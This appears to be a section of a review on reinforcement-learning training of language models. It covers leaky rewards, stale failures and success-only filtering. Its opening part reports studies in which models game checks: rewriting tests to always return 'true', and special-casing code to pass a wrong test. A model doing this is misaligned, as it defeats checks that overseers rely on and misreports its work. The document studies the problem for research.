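Researchers can measure false success more clearly in code, because they can run more tests than the reward uses. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of a small model on the same 250 programming tasks with two rewards. One reward used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about a hundred. Under the original tests, 8.82% of the programs that earned a reward failed the larger set. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these failures and confirmed that about 48% of the programs were wrong (uncertainty range 36 to 61%). Many of the others failed only because of faults in the extra tests.

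A non-zero-return filter would have stored all 2,821 programs. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra tests, so only false passes received positive advantage.

Even so, after 400 training steps, the model trained on the weaker tests was only 0.20 points behind on new tasks, and the statistical upper limit on the gap was 0.75 points. The share of false passes didn't grow, and untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. But these runs used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained them on fresh programs, so they don't show what would happen if a buffer replayed the same wrong programs many times.

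In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found much greater harm from a smaller share of false successes. In their task, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the solution file and the file that tests it. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 attempts, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or nearly 190, had passed by tampering, for instance by rewriting the test to always return "true".

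The researchers trained smaller models to imitate the filtered examples, then gave them ordinary reinforcement learning with the same test as the reward. Only two of eight models learned to tamper without the imitation stage. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had previously solved the task honestly tampered in 96.3% of its final answers when trained with this stage. Nearly all of these answers disabled the test, as the stored examples did. One model that learned to tamper without examples changed the target number instead. A Llama model of similar size hardly tampered even after imitation.

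The most important difference between the two experiments is probably that a wrong program that slips past three weak tests works on only one task, while disabling the test works on all of them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grading errors and concluded that the error rate matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce the error. In one controlled test they describe, a grader wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

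*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that the outcome depends mainly on how often the model shows the rewarded behaviour at the start and how well that behaviour fits the true goal. In one example from the paper, a grader that accepted wrong numbers on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse models. The one-sided errors probably taught the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

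### Removing the exploits is not always enough

Khalifa and colleagues also used a separate check of the arithmetic to remove the tampered examples before the imitation stage. Removing these visible exploits was enough to prevent nearly all tampering by the same Qwen model during reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of the problems, more than under any other remedy they tried.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found a case where it was not. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the listed tests was wrong. A model could pass that test only by special-casing it, which means writing code that returns the expected wrong output for that particular input. The experiment had four steps:

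1. Generate solutions under a prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. The model did so 28% of the time.
2. Keep only honest solutions, using another model as a judge and then checking by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. Remove the instruction to special-case from the prompts, and train the model on the honest solutions together with their reasoning.
4. Test the model on new problems of the same kind.

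After training, the model special-cased its code more often. When the researchers kept the original prompt during training, the rate fell, as one would expect from training on honest solutions.

The most likely explanation is that the model learned from the reasoning that came before the honest code. In half of the reasoning traces, the model mentioned the tests, and in 32% it said it intended to pass them. In some, it considered special-casing before writing a correct program. Training without the original instruction taught the model to reason this way unprompted. But the researchers had not yet tested training on the code alone, which would show whether the reasoning causes the effect.

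Training on the same examples increased special-casing in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already did it often. In every model, special-casing was still more common than after training with the original prompt. The researchers tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think this procedure explains the cheating seen in leading models.

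A replay buffer could create the same mismatch if designers collected attempts under one prompt and replayed them under another. Azarbal has since described a method that reverses the mismatch by generating answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then training the model on them under prompts that tolerate it more.

### What a check on the process adds

A filter based on return treats any two attempts with the same return alike, so it can't distinguish a program that solves the problem from one that reached the right answer by chance or disabled the test. Raising the required return doesn't help when the false success already has the highest possible score. The designer needs other evidence of how the attempt earned its reward.

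That evidence can be as simple as a changed file. In Countdown-Code, a model that hadn't solved the problem could pass only by changing a file, so comparing the files before and after would catch every case. When Khalifa and colleagues penalised tampering during reinforcement learning, the tampering rate fell below 20% and the model kept improving at the real task.

Faulty reasoning is harder to detect. Ding and colleagues trained a smaller judge to find the first wrong step in an answer, then changed the reward so that a correct answer earns 1 if its reasoning is sound and 0 if it is flawed, while a wrong answer earns −1. Under GRPO, the effect of the 0 reward changes as the model improves. Suppose a group of eight has one sound answer, one flawed and six wrong. The average reward is −0.625, so the flawed answer has an advantage of +0.625 before scaling. With five sound answers, one flawed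 and two wrong, the average is +0.375 and the flawed answer's advantage is negative. A positive-advantage filter would therefore keep correct answers with flawed reasoning while the model has little else to learn from, and drop them once sound answers outnumber wrong ones.

This reward reduced flawed answers and raised accuracy on two maths benchmarks and one science benchmark, and added less than 20% to the training time. An early trial also supports giving flawed successes some credit at first, because giving them the same penalty as wrong answers raised final accuracy but slowed the gains.

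A model can exploit a process check too. Ding and colleagues rewarded a model for the proportion of steps that were correct before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was sure of, and its progress stalled. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a judge of individual steps, in which 43% of the gain in reward depended on wording and disappeared when researchers rephrased the answers. In another study they cite, training was safer when the step judge scored only groups in which every final answer was wrong.

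Repeated checks can reduce a judge's errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) checks each piece of reasoning three times. If a judge wrongly accepts 20% of flawed reasoning and wrongly rejects 10% of sound reasoning, and its errors are independent, requiring all three checks to pass lowers wrong acceptances to 0.8% but raises wrong rejections to 27%. However, the errors are rarely independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

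Formal proof gives the strictest check on reasoning, because a program such as Lean verifies every step. But the program confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If someone mistranslated the original problem into that statement, a valid proof can earn the full reward for solving a different problem.

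## Replaying old language-model answers with and without the failures

Even if every stored success is sound, a designer still has to decide what to do with the stored failures. Many training systems reuse answers from an older version of the model because generating and grading new ones can be slow. Successes and failures among these old answers have very different effects, and training on both in the ordinary way can ruin the model.

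### Why a stale failure keeps pushing

For simplicity, we can treat each whole answer as a single option with current probability *p*. With a step size of 1, training on it as a success raises its raw score, or logit, by 1 − *p*, and training on it as a failure lowers the logit by the same amount. Successes therefore have less effect as *p* nears 1, but failures still lower the logit by almost 1 when *p* is near 0.

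This does no harm with fresh data, because the model rarely produces an answer it has almost unlearned, so the failure drops out of the training data. But a stored failure keeps appearing in replay as often as before. The table follows a failure that the old policy produced 30% of the time. Its last two columns multiply the push by how often the failure appears in the data.

| Probability now | Push per use | Average push, fresh answers | Average push, stored answers |
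|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.297 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.3 |

*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a failure's push on the model never weakens with repeated use, and that a success's push never strengthens if the steps are small. Suppose a model has only two possible answers and a step size of 0.1. After enough replays of the failure, each further replay cuts its probability by about 18%, however rare it already is. A language model uses the same parameters for every answer, so continuing to lower the probability of text it would no longer write can also change the text it does write.

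The effect is stronger for a robot that draws its actions from a bell curve, because the push is proportional to the distance between the stored action and the policy's current average. Each replay of a failure moves that average further away, so the next push is larger.

### An objective with no upper limit

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, reach the same conclusion from the quantity that the updates maximise. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient update with the reward as its weight. Let μ(y) be the probability of answer *y* under the old policy and π(y) its probability under the current one. If a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, plain REINFORCE on stored answers maximises

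(sum over successes of μ(y) log π(y)) − (sum over failures of μ(y) log π(y))

The success term can't exceed zero, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, but the failure term has no upper limit. A failure with μ = 0.1 adds 1.38 to the objective when its current probability is one in a million, and 2.76 when its probability is one in a trillion. That drop in probability can raise the model's average reward by at most 0.000002, yet the updates keep pushing the probability down.

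Dropping the failures leaves only the bounded term, so the objective is highest when the model gives each old success y with probability proportional to μ(y) times its reward. If the old policy gave one correct answer 30% of the time, another 20%, and a wrong answer otherwise, the target is 60% for the first correct answer and 40% for the second. Having a definite target makes training stable, but the target comes entirely from the old data. A question with no stored success contributes nothing, and the model can make only limited progress before it needs new answers.

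Subtracting a baseline *c* from every reward doesn't resolve this. Le Roux and colleagues show that a negative baseline pulls the model towards the old policy and a positive one pushes it away. To guarantee an upper limit in general, the baseline has to be as low as the worst reward, which is −1 here. Each failure then has a weight of zero, so the model again trains only on successes.

### Full weight for successes, fading weight for failures

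Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) keeps the failures but reduces their weight as the model moves away from them:

- A success has a weight equal to its reward.
- A failure has a weight equal to its reward times min(1, π(y)/μ(y)), an importance ratio capped at 1.

In the table above, the stored failure whose probability has fallen from 0.3 to 0.01 now has a thirtieth of its original weight. Its average push drops from 0.297 to 0.0099, the same as with fresh answers. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this objective has an upper limit, and that the limit disappears if failures keep any fixed minimum weight above zero.

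Successes carry no ratio, as in self-imitation learning, so the model can still recover a correct answer that it has almost stopped giving.

PPO also treats successes and failures differently, but it stops learning from a stored answer early. With its usual limit of 0.2, a failure has no further effect once its probability falls to 80% of its old value, and a success has none once its probability rises to 120%. This works well when the model makes only a few updates before generating new answers, but on older data, most answers soon fall outside the 80% to 120% range.

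### Tests on mathematics problems

Le Roux and colleagues trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions. The model first generated 16 answers to each GSM8K training question and 32 to each MATH training question. The researchers then trained it on those answers in a single pass, without generating more and without penalizing it for drifting from the original model.

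On GSM8K, plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its answers lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the grading program needed to find the result. PPO made little progress. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, did better but stayed well below TOPR.

Training on the successes alone was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy than TOPR. Much of the difference came from hard questions. Including the failures reduced the number of test questions on which the model found few or no correct answers. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the original model's accuracy.

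Under the default settings, the cap on the ratio mattered less than the theory might suggest, and an uncapped ratio did as well as TOPR. Those settings also limited the size of each gradient, and only about a third of the data were failures. When the researchers raised the share of failures to 60% and loosened the gradient limit a hundredfold, TOPR still improved on the original model, but the uncapped version made it worse. The uncapped version gave invalid final answers 31% of the time, compared with 12% for the original model.

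### The best share of successes

A baseline changes how much the successes count relative to the failures. With rewards of +1 and −1, each success has a weight of 1 − c and each failure a weight of 1 + c. If a share *p* of the stored answers is correct, the effective share of successes is

p(1 − c) / (1 + (1 − 2p)c)

With p = 0.5 and c = 0.8, half the answers are correct, but they carry only 10% of the total weight (0.5 × 0.2 / 1 = 0.1). With c = −1, their effective share is 100%, because the failures have no weight.

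Le Roux and colleagues built two sets of 50,000 answers, one with 10% successes and one with 50%, and varied the baseline to change the successes' effective share from 1% to 100%. For both sets, accuracy was highest at a share of about 10 to 20% and fell markedly above 50%. A success-only filter sets the share to 100%, far above the best range, at least for a method that reduces the weight of stale failures. The shares are calculated before the ratio reduces the failures' weights, so at the best settings the failures' real influence is less than 80 to 90% and falls during training.

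One explanation is that including failures shifts training towards hard questions. Suppose the model solves an easy question in 60 of 64 attempts and a hard one in 4 of 64. Success-only training gives the easy question 15 times as much weight as the hard one. With c = 0.8, the easy question has a total weight of 19.2 and the hard one 108.8, so the hard question counts almost six times as much. The effective share that gave the best accuracy also shifted weight towards hard questions, although that is only a correlation.

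Failures can also make each update more precise. If a success and a failure have equal weight, their side effects on unsampled answers cancel out, and the update mainly moves probability from the wrong answer to the right one.

Because low shares of successes worked well, Le Roux and colleagues tried discarding most of them. They sampled 64 answers to each problem, kept only the first correct one, and filled the rest of the batch with randomly chosen failures. They call this Anna Karenina sampling, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Over several rounds of training on GSM8K, it reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for random sampling.

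The scheme did less well in the early rounds on MATH, when the model solved few problems and needed all its correct answers. It also relies on correct answers to a problem being similar. If a problem has several distinct solutions, keeping one answer per round exposes the model to fewer of them.

### Lowering the baseline

In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) train on stored answers without an importance ratio. Their method, AsymRE, weights each answer by r − V, where r is the reward and V is the baseline. They set V slightly below the old policy's average reward, which gives successes somewhat more weight and failures somewhat less.

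They prove where training ends if the model keeps using the same data and has a separate logit for each answer. Write V̄ for the old policy's average reward. If V is below V̄, the final probability of answer *y* is

max(μ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ, 0) / (V̄ − V)

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The table applies this to the earlier example, with two correct answers at 30% and 20% and a wrong one at 50%. The average reward is 0.

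| Baseline | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| −1 (successes only) | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| −0.5 | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| −0.2 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0 (the average) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the baseline towards the average eliminates the second correct answer only because the old policy gave it less often. Every baseline from −1 to 0 gives perfect accuracy on this question, so the loss would not show up in accuracy.

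The loss does affect accuracy when the rarer answer is the better one. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a choice between three actions to show that plain REINFORCE on old data can settle on a worse policy. Suppose the actions earn 0, 0.8 and 1, and the old policy chose them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. With the average reward, 0.58, as the baseline, each update moves the logits by the same average amounts, −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042, so the agent ends up always choosing the action worth 0.8. With a baseline of 0, it chooses the best action 17% of the time after one round. If it then collects new data and repeats the process, this rises to 21% and keeps rising.

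Arnal and colleagues prove that with a baseline below the average reward, the average never falls from one round to the next. Reaching the best possible reward requires a low enough baseline, but a very low one slows progress. They tested this on a choice between 100 actions, where the old policy averaged just over 0.54 and the best action earned 0.999. With a baseline at or above that average, the policy kept only one mediocre action, and 40 rounds of new data did not correct this. Baselines of 0.525 and 0.54, just below the average, also ended with lower rewards than baselines of 0.5 or less.

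These proofs and the one for TOPR are both correct, though they seem to conflict. The TOPR proof shows that giving failures any fixed weight leaves the objective without an upper limit. In the example, with a baseline between −1 and 0, the wrong answer's logit keeps falling and the objective keeps rising, but the probabilities still settle. This is harmless in a table with a separate logit for each answer, but a language model has no such table, so the guarantee may not carry over.

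### How small a shift is enough

Arnal and colleagues then trained two language models on MATH, Llama with 8 billion parameters and Qwen with 3 billion. They generated the answers with a model that they replaced only every 250 training steps. For the baseline, they added a shift δ to the average reward of eight answers to the same question. With Llama, all seven runs with δ = 0 collapsed, while the seven with δ = −0.1 stayed stable. Accuracy generally rose as the shift approached zero from below, then fell sharply at zero. AsymRE learned faster than GRPO on these stale answers and finished with higher accuracy, though Arnal and colleagues call for more tests before drawing a firm conclusion.

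A shift of −0.1 is far from a success-only filter. If half the answers to a question are correct, a success has a weight of 1.1 and a failure −0.9, so successes have an effective share of 55%. TOPR did best with a far smaller share of successes, probably because its ratio reduces the weight of a failure as the model becomes less likely to produce it. AsymRE doesn't reduce that weight as the model changes, so the designer has to limit the influence of failures from the start.

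The shift also has an odd effect on questions where all eight answers are wrong. Their average reward is −1, so the baseline is −1.1 and every wrong answer has a weight of +0.1. The model then imitates its old mistakes slightly. This follows from splitting the weight into two parts:

r − (average + δ) = (r − average) − δ

The first part is ordinary REINFORCE. With δ = −0.1, the second part adds 0.1 to the weight of every stored answer, right or wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore interpret AsymRE as REINFORCE plus a term that keeps the model close to the policy that generated the data. The shift may thus stabilise training much as CLEAR's drift penalty did in Minecraft. Their analysis also supports steering the update through the choice of data, by discarding some low-reward answers or giving high-reward ones more weight.

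In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) show that once a model has found the best policy, a broad class of updates on old data can leave that policy unchanged in only two ways. The updates can use the importance ratio of the whole answer, which becomes extremely erratic as answers grow longer, or they can add a KL penalty for departing from a reference model and use the right baseline.

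For example, suppose the reference model gives a right and a wrong answer equal probability, and the penalty has a strength of 0.5. The best trade-off between reward and penalty gives the right answer 88% of the time. The right answer then has a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.28. The wrong answer has a reward of 0 plus a credit of 0.72, because the model gives it less often than the reference model does. Both totals are 0.72, so with a baseline of 0.72 both advantages are zero, and old data can't change the model, whichever policy produced them.

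Cao and colleagues describe lowering that baseline by a constant as a form of pessimism, which means distrusting answers that the data cover poorly. With this shift, their guarantee requires data that cover one good policy well, rather than every policy the model might learn, and the trained model can then approximately match that good policy.

### Near and distant failures

Huo and colleagues study which failures are harmful. They measure a stored answer's distance from the current model by −log π(y), which rises as the model becomes less likely to produce that answer. They also compare the total weight of the failures with that of the successes.

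Suppose an agent chooses a number, and its stored successes average 2 and its failures average 1. Trained on successes alone, it settles at 2. If it is also trained away from the failures, and they have half the total weight of the successes, it settles at 3. At 90% of the weight, it settles at 11, and at equal weight it never settles. Giving the failures moderate weight can therefore take the agent beyond anything in its stored successes, which training on successes alone can't do. Whether that helps depends on the task, since 3 might be the best number but 11 might be useless.

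In a simulated task, Huo and colleagues ran experiments that differed only in which failures they removed. Removing the near failures hardly reduced the number of collapsed runs. Removing the distant failures, limiting their weight, or reducing the weight of all failures prevented collapse. In a separate test, a moderate weight on failures raised the reward above the success-only level, and a large weight caused collapse. But the researchers had placed the best action in the direction that the failures pushed, so the test shows that failures can help but not how often they do.

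Their method, Dynamic Remoteness-Aware Policy Optimization (DRPO), leaves successes and near failures alone and shrinks the weight of distant failures. For a single choice, the weight of a failure is

min(1, (π(y)/π₀)^β)

where π₀ is a threshold probability and β controls how fast the weight falls. With π₀ = 0.01 and β = 1, a failure that the model now produces one time in a thousand has a tenth of its original weight. TOPR is the case in which β is 1 and the threshold is the old policy's probability for that answer. DRPO's threshold doesn't depend on the old policy, so the system doesn't have to store the old probabilities.

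The researchers compared the methods on a four-number version of Countdown, the puzzle that Khalifa and colleagues also used. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model repeatedly on one fixed collection of correct and wrong answers. Its pass@8 was 15.7% with DRPO, 14.4% with AsymRE, 14.4% with a variant of TOPR rather than the original method, 14.0% with successes only and 8.5% with DPO. The differences among the first four are small, and the researchers chose each method's settings by its results on the same puzzles. The experiment gives some support for keeping near failures, but it doesn't establish how best to reduce the distant ones.

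### Masking and scaling in larger systems

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a filter of this kind in a large training run. DeepSeek generates a large batch of answers and splits it across several updates, so the later updates use slightly stale data. The generation software and the training software also compute slightly different probabilities. DeepSeek measures staleness using the probabilities recorded when the model generated the answer, so the measure includes both effects.

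The rule drops an answer from the main loss only if both of these conditions hold:

1. Its advantage is negative.
2. The average over its tokens of log(old probability / current probability) is above a threshold.

If every token has become 10% less likely, the average drop in log-probability is about 0.105. Correct answers stay in training however much less likely they have become, and so do wrong answers that the current model might still give. DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, whereas very stale failures can mislead or destabilise it. The company reports that masking stabilised some otherwise unstable training runs, but gives no measurements of the effect.

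Averaging over tokens makes a large difference for long answers. If each token in a 1,000-token failure has become 1% less likely, the average drift is only 0.01. TOPR multiplies the token ratios instead, which gives the failure a weight of about 0.00004 and nearly removes it. A method based on whole-answer ratios may therefore behave much like a success-only filter on long reasoning, even after the model has changed only slightly.

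A designer who doesn't want to store old probabilities can give every failure less weight. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ASymPO*, using a system that generates answers and trains at the same time. They compared GRPO, which uses the old probabilities, with three methods that don't. The first weighted successes and failures normally. The second, SPO, multiplied the weight of every failure by 0.2. The third, ASymPO, divided each answer's loss by the average of −log π over its tokens, so an unlikely answer counts less, whether right or wrong. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

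| Model | Normal weights | GRPO | SPO | ASymPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | collapsed | 37.5% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | collapsed | 30.8% | 29.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3, 4B | collapsed | 45.5% | 45.5% | 45.1% |

Both adjustments prevented the collapse, but neither consistently beat GRPO, and their main benefit was a simpler system. Liu and colleagues describe removing the failures completely as weak, but give no scores for it. SPO's fixed weight of 0.2 leaves the objective without an upper limit, so training may still become unstable in runs longer than these, which lasted about three passes over 4,000 problems.

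*BAPO* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry for individual tokens. Including more low-probability tokens from successes in the update improved performance and slowed the fall in entropy, while including more from failures had the opposite effects.

Favouring successes can protect a model from stale failures, but it can narrow the model's behaviour when the answers are fresh. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) varied the relative weight of successes and failures while training models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on programming problems, using answers the models had just generated. Extra weight on successes made entropy collapse, because correct answers resemble one another and the model concentrated on a narrow set of them. Extra weight on failures kept entropy high and sped up early learning, but later gains faded and pass@100 fell. Failures differ so much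 that most of their effects cancelled out, leaving updates that changed the model in essentially one direction.

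## Training on fresh successes and dropping prompts without any

When a model trains on answers it has just generated, old failures can't keep disrupting its training, so a designer needs another reason to discard wrong answers, such as simplicity. Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), also known as rejection sampling, generates several answers to each prompt, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest, without a value estimate or an advantage. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that this simpler method reduced accuracy very little, at least at first.

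### A simple method that nearly matches GRPO

Xiong and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, on a collection of about 860,000 maths problems that range from school exercises to olympiad questions. In each iteration the model gave four answers to each of 1,024 prompts. A correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1. Besides PPO and GRPO, they compared these methods:

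- RAFT imitates every correct answer with equal weight.
- RAFT++ adds an importance ratio and PPO's clipping, because the model makes more than one update on each batch.
- Plain REINFORCE weights each answer by its reward, with no baseline.
- Reinforce-Rej is plain REINFORCE without the prompts whose four answers are all correct or all wrong.

The table gives average accuracy on three sets of maths problems.

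| Method | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Plain REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++'s final score was within a point of GRPO's on both models. The scores are reported without any measure of variation between runs, so the smallest gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. With the importance ratio but no clipping, RAFT++ did worse than ordinary RAFT.

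The difference between the methods is clearer in the learning curves than in the final scores. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed sharply, and GRPO overtook it. Policy entropy fell much faster under RAFT++, and the slowdown came once entropy had settled at a low level. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to lost exploration. They tested this by raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, so that an unlikely token in a correct answer could gain more probability in each round. Entropy then stayed higher, and the Llama model did better late in training.

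### Which prompts harm plain REINFORCE

On Llama, plain REINFORCE did worse than RAFT even though it used more of the data. Without a baseline, a prompt with four wrong answers gives each of them a weight of −1, so the model unlearns all four without any example of what to do instead. GRPO gives all four a weight of zero. To see how much this matters, Xiong and colleagues changed plain REINFORCE in several ways and compared the training rewards on Llama:

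- Dropping the all-wrong prompts produced the largest gain.
- Dropping the all-correct prompts did little.
- Dropping both gave slightly higher rewards and steadier entropy.
- Dividing by the group's standard deviation as well added almost nothing.
- Subtracting the group's mean reward, without dropping any prompts, did not raise the reward and moved the model further from its starting point.

They conclude that much of GRPO's gain over plain REINFORCE comes from ignoring all-wrong prompts. The last result doesn't fit this conclusion well, because subtracting the mean also gives every answer in an all-wrong group a weight of zero and should have brought the same benefit. The two variants do weight mixed groups differently. With one correct answer in four, Reinforce-Rej uses weights of +1, −1, −1 and −1, and mean subtraction uses +1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The experiment is good evidence that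 all-wrong prompts harm REINFORCE without a baseline, but it covers one model and doesn't fully explain what GRPO adds.

A much larger study supports the finding about the standard deviation. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters using the group's standard deviation, the whole batch's, or neither, and the three versions performed similarly.

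### The average update points the same way

It isn't obvious why dropping the wrong answers should change anything. Let *p* be the probability that the current model answers a prompt correctly, and let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

1. Suppose each correct answer has a weight of 1 and each wrong one 0. The average update is the sum of π(y) ∇ log π(y) over the correct answers. Since π(y) ∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y), this sum is ∇p, the direction that raises the chance of a correct answer fastest.
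2. The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so the same sum over every answer is zero. Over the wrong answers alone it is therefore −∇p.
3. With a baseline *b*, a correct answer has a weight of 1 − b and a wrong one −b. The correct answers contribute (1 − b)∇p and the wrong ones b∇p, which add up to ∇p.

For any one prompt, discarding the wrong answers multiplies the average update by 1 − b without changing its direction. If b is 0.75, the update is a quarter as large. If b is 0, the update stays the same, which is why *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) can describe RAFT as a special case of REINFORCE.

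When a model trains on many prompts at once, the multiplier determines how much each prompt counts. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) gives a general formula for it. The multiplier is the weight an answer would get if it were correct minus the weight it would get if it were wrong, averaged over *s*, the number of correct answers among the others in the group. With very large groups, the multiplier for GRPO approaches 1/√(p(1−p)). For a version of RAFT that averages over each prompt's correct answers, it approaches 1/p, so the model in effect maximises log *p*.

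However, groups are often small. The table applies the formula to groups of four, the size Xiong and colleagues used. Only comparisons within a row matter, because changing the learning rate would rescale the whole row.

| Method, with four answers per prompt | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only, each with weight 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answers only, averaged for each prompt | 3.94 | 3.44 | 1.88 | 1.11 |
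| Plain REINFORCE, rewards +1 and −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, without all-wrong prompts | 1.03 | 1.27 | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| The same, without all-wrong or all-correct prompts | 1.03 | 1.27 | 1.75 | 1.27 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.69 |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 1.71 | 1.52 | 0.81 | 0.17 |

The values in GRPO's row are almost constant. With four answers per prompt, GRPO's average update is nearly proportional to that of a method that imitates every correct answer equally, so the average update can't explain why one method kept improving after the other stalled.

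Dropping the all-wrong prompts from plain REINFORCE shifts training towards easier prompts. It nearly halves the average update from a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time and has no visible effect on one that it solves 90% of the time. Half of plain REINFORCE's average progress on the hard prompt comes from wrong answers, but these make up 99 of every 100 answers, and each update on one mostly lowers the probability of ordinary text. The filter removes a lot of noise and only a little useful signal, which is probably why it helped. A positive-advantage filter on GRPO shifts training towards harder prompts instead, because a correct answer to an easy prompt scores barely above its group's average.

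Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one multiplier over another. A model flexible enough to solve every prompt would reach the same optimum with any multiplier, though perhaps at different speeds.

### What the average leaves out

Each update uses only a few sampled answers, and this randomness affects success-only training most on prompts that the model has already mastered. Suppose a model always solves a problem, using each of two methods half the time. It samples one answer and trains on it with a weight of 1 and a step size of 1. The probability of the sampled method rises to 0.73, and entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.58. The average update over the two possible draws is zero, but entropy falls whichever method the model samples. The model is then more likely to sample the same method next time and reinforce it again. Under GRPO, an all-correct group has no effect, so this drift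 stops once the model solves a prompt reliably.

With penalties, random errors partly cancel instead of building up. If the two methods were both wrong, a penalty on the first would make the second more common, so the next penalty would more often fall on the second.

The derivation also assumes that the model samples from exactly the distribution it is training. Many systems never sample the least likely tokens, or they sample at a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the sampler leaves out the last, so it draws the first two with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375. If every sampled token has a weight of 1, the three scores change on average by +0.125, +0.075 and −0.2, even if all three tokens are equally good.

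Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, prove that this holds for any sampler that favours likely tokens. For a small step, adding the same positive number to every advantage lowers entropy on average, and adding a negative number raises it. In a 2-billion-parameter model, making four clipped updates per batch instead of one increased the drift sevenfold. Per-token importance ratios left 98% of the drift in place, while exact sampling nearly eliminated it. They did not test a success-only filter, but such a filter leaves only positive weights, so by their result it should narrow the policy wherever the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens.

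### Training on one half of the data at a time

Zhu and colleagues, whose account of positive and negative updates was introduced earlier, also trained some models only on correct answers and others only on wrong ones. This comparison directly tests the argument above. Maximising the probability of a correct answer is the same goal as minimising the probability of a wrong one, so both kinds of training have the same average update. Any difference in results must come from how training samples and repeats that update.

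They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on 7,500 problems with eight answers to each. Their weighted version gives wrong answers full weight and multiplies the weight of correct ones by 0.1.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
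| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, correct answers at 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training on only correct answers and training on only wrong answers both greatly improved pass@1 on MATH, but training on only correct answers lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. After that run, the model could in practice no longer solve some problems that the original model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. Entropy fell rapidly in this run but stayed close to the original level in the run with only wrong answers. The AIME results show the same pattern but are weaker evidence, because the contest has only 30 problems and each one changes pass@256 by 3.3 points.

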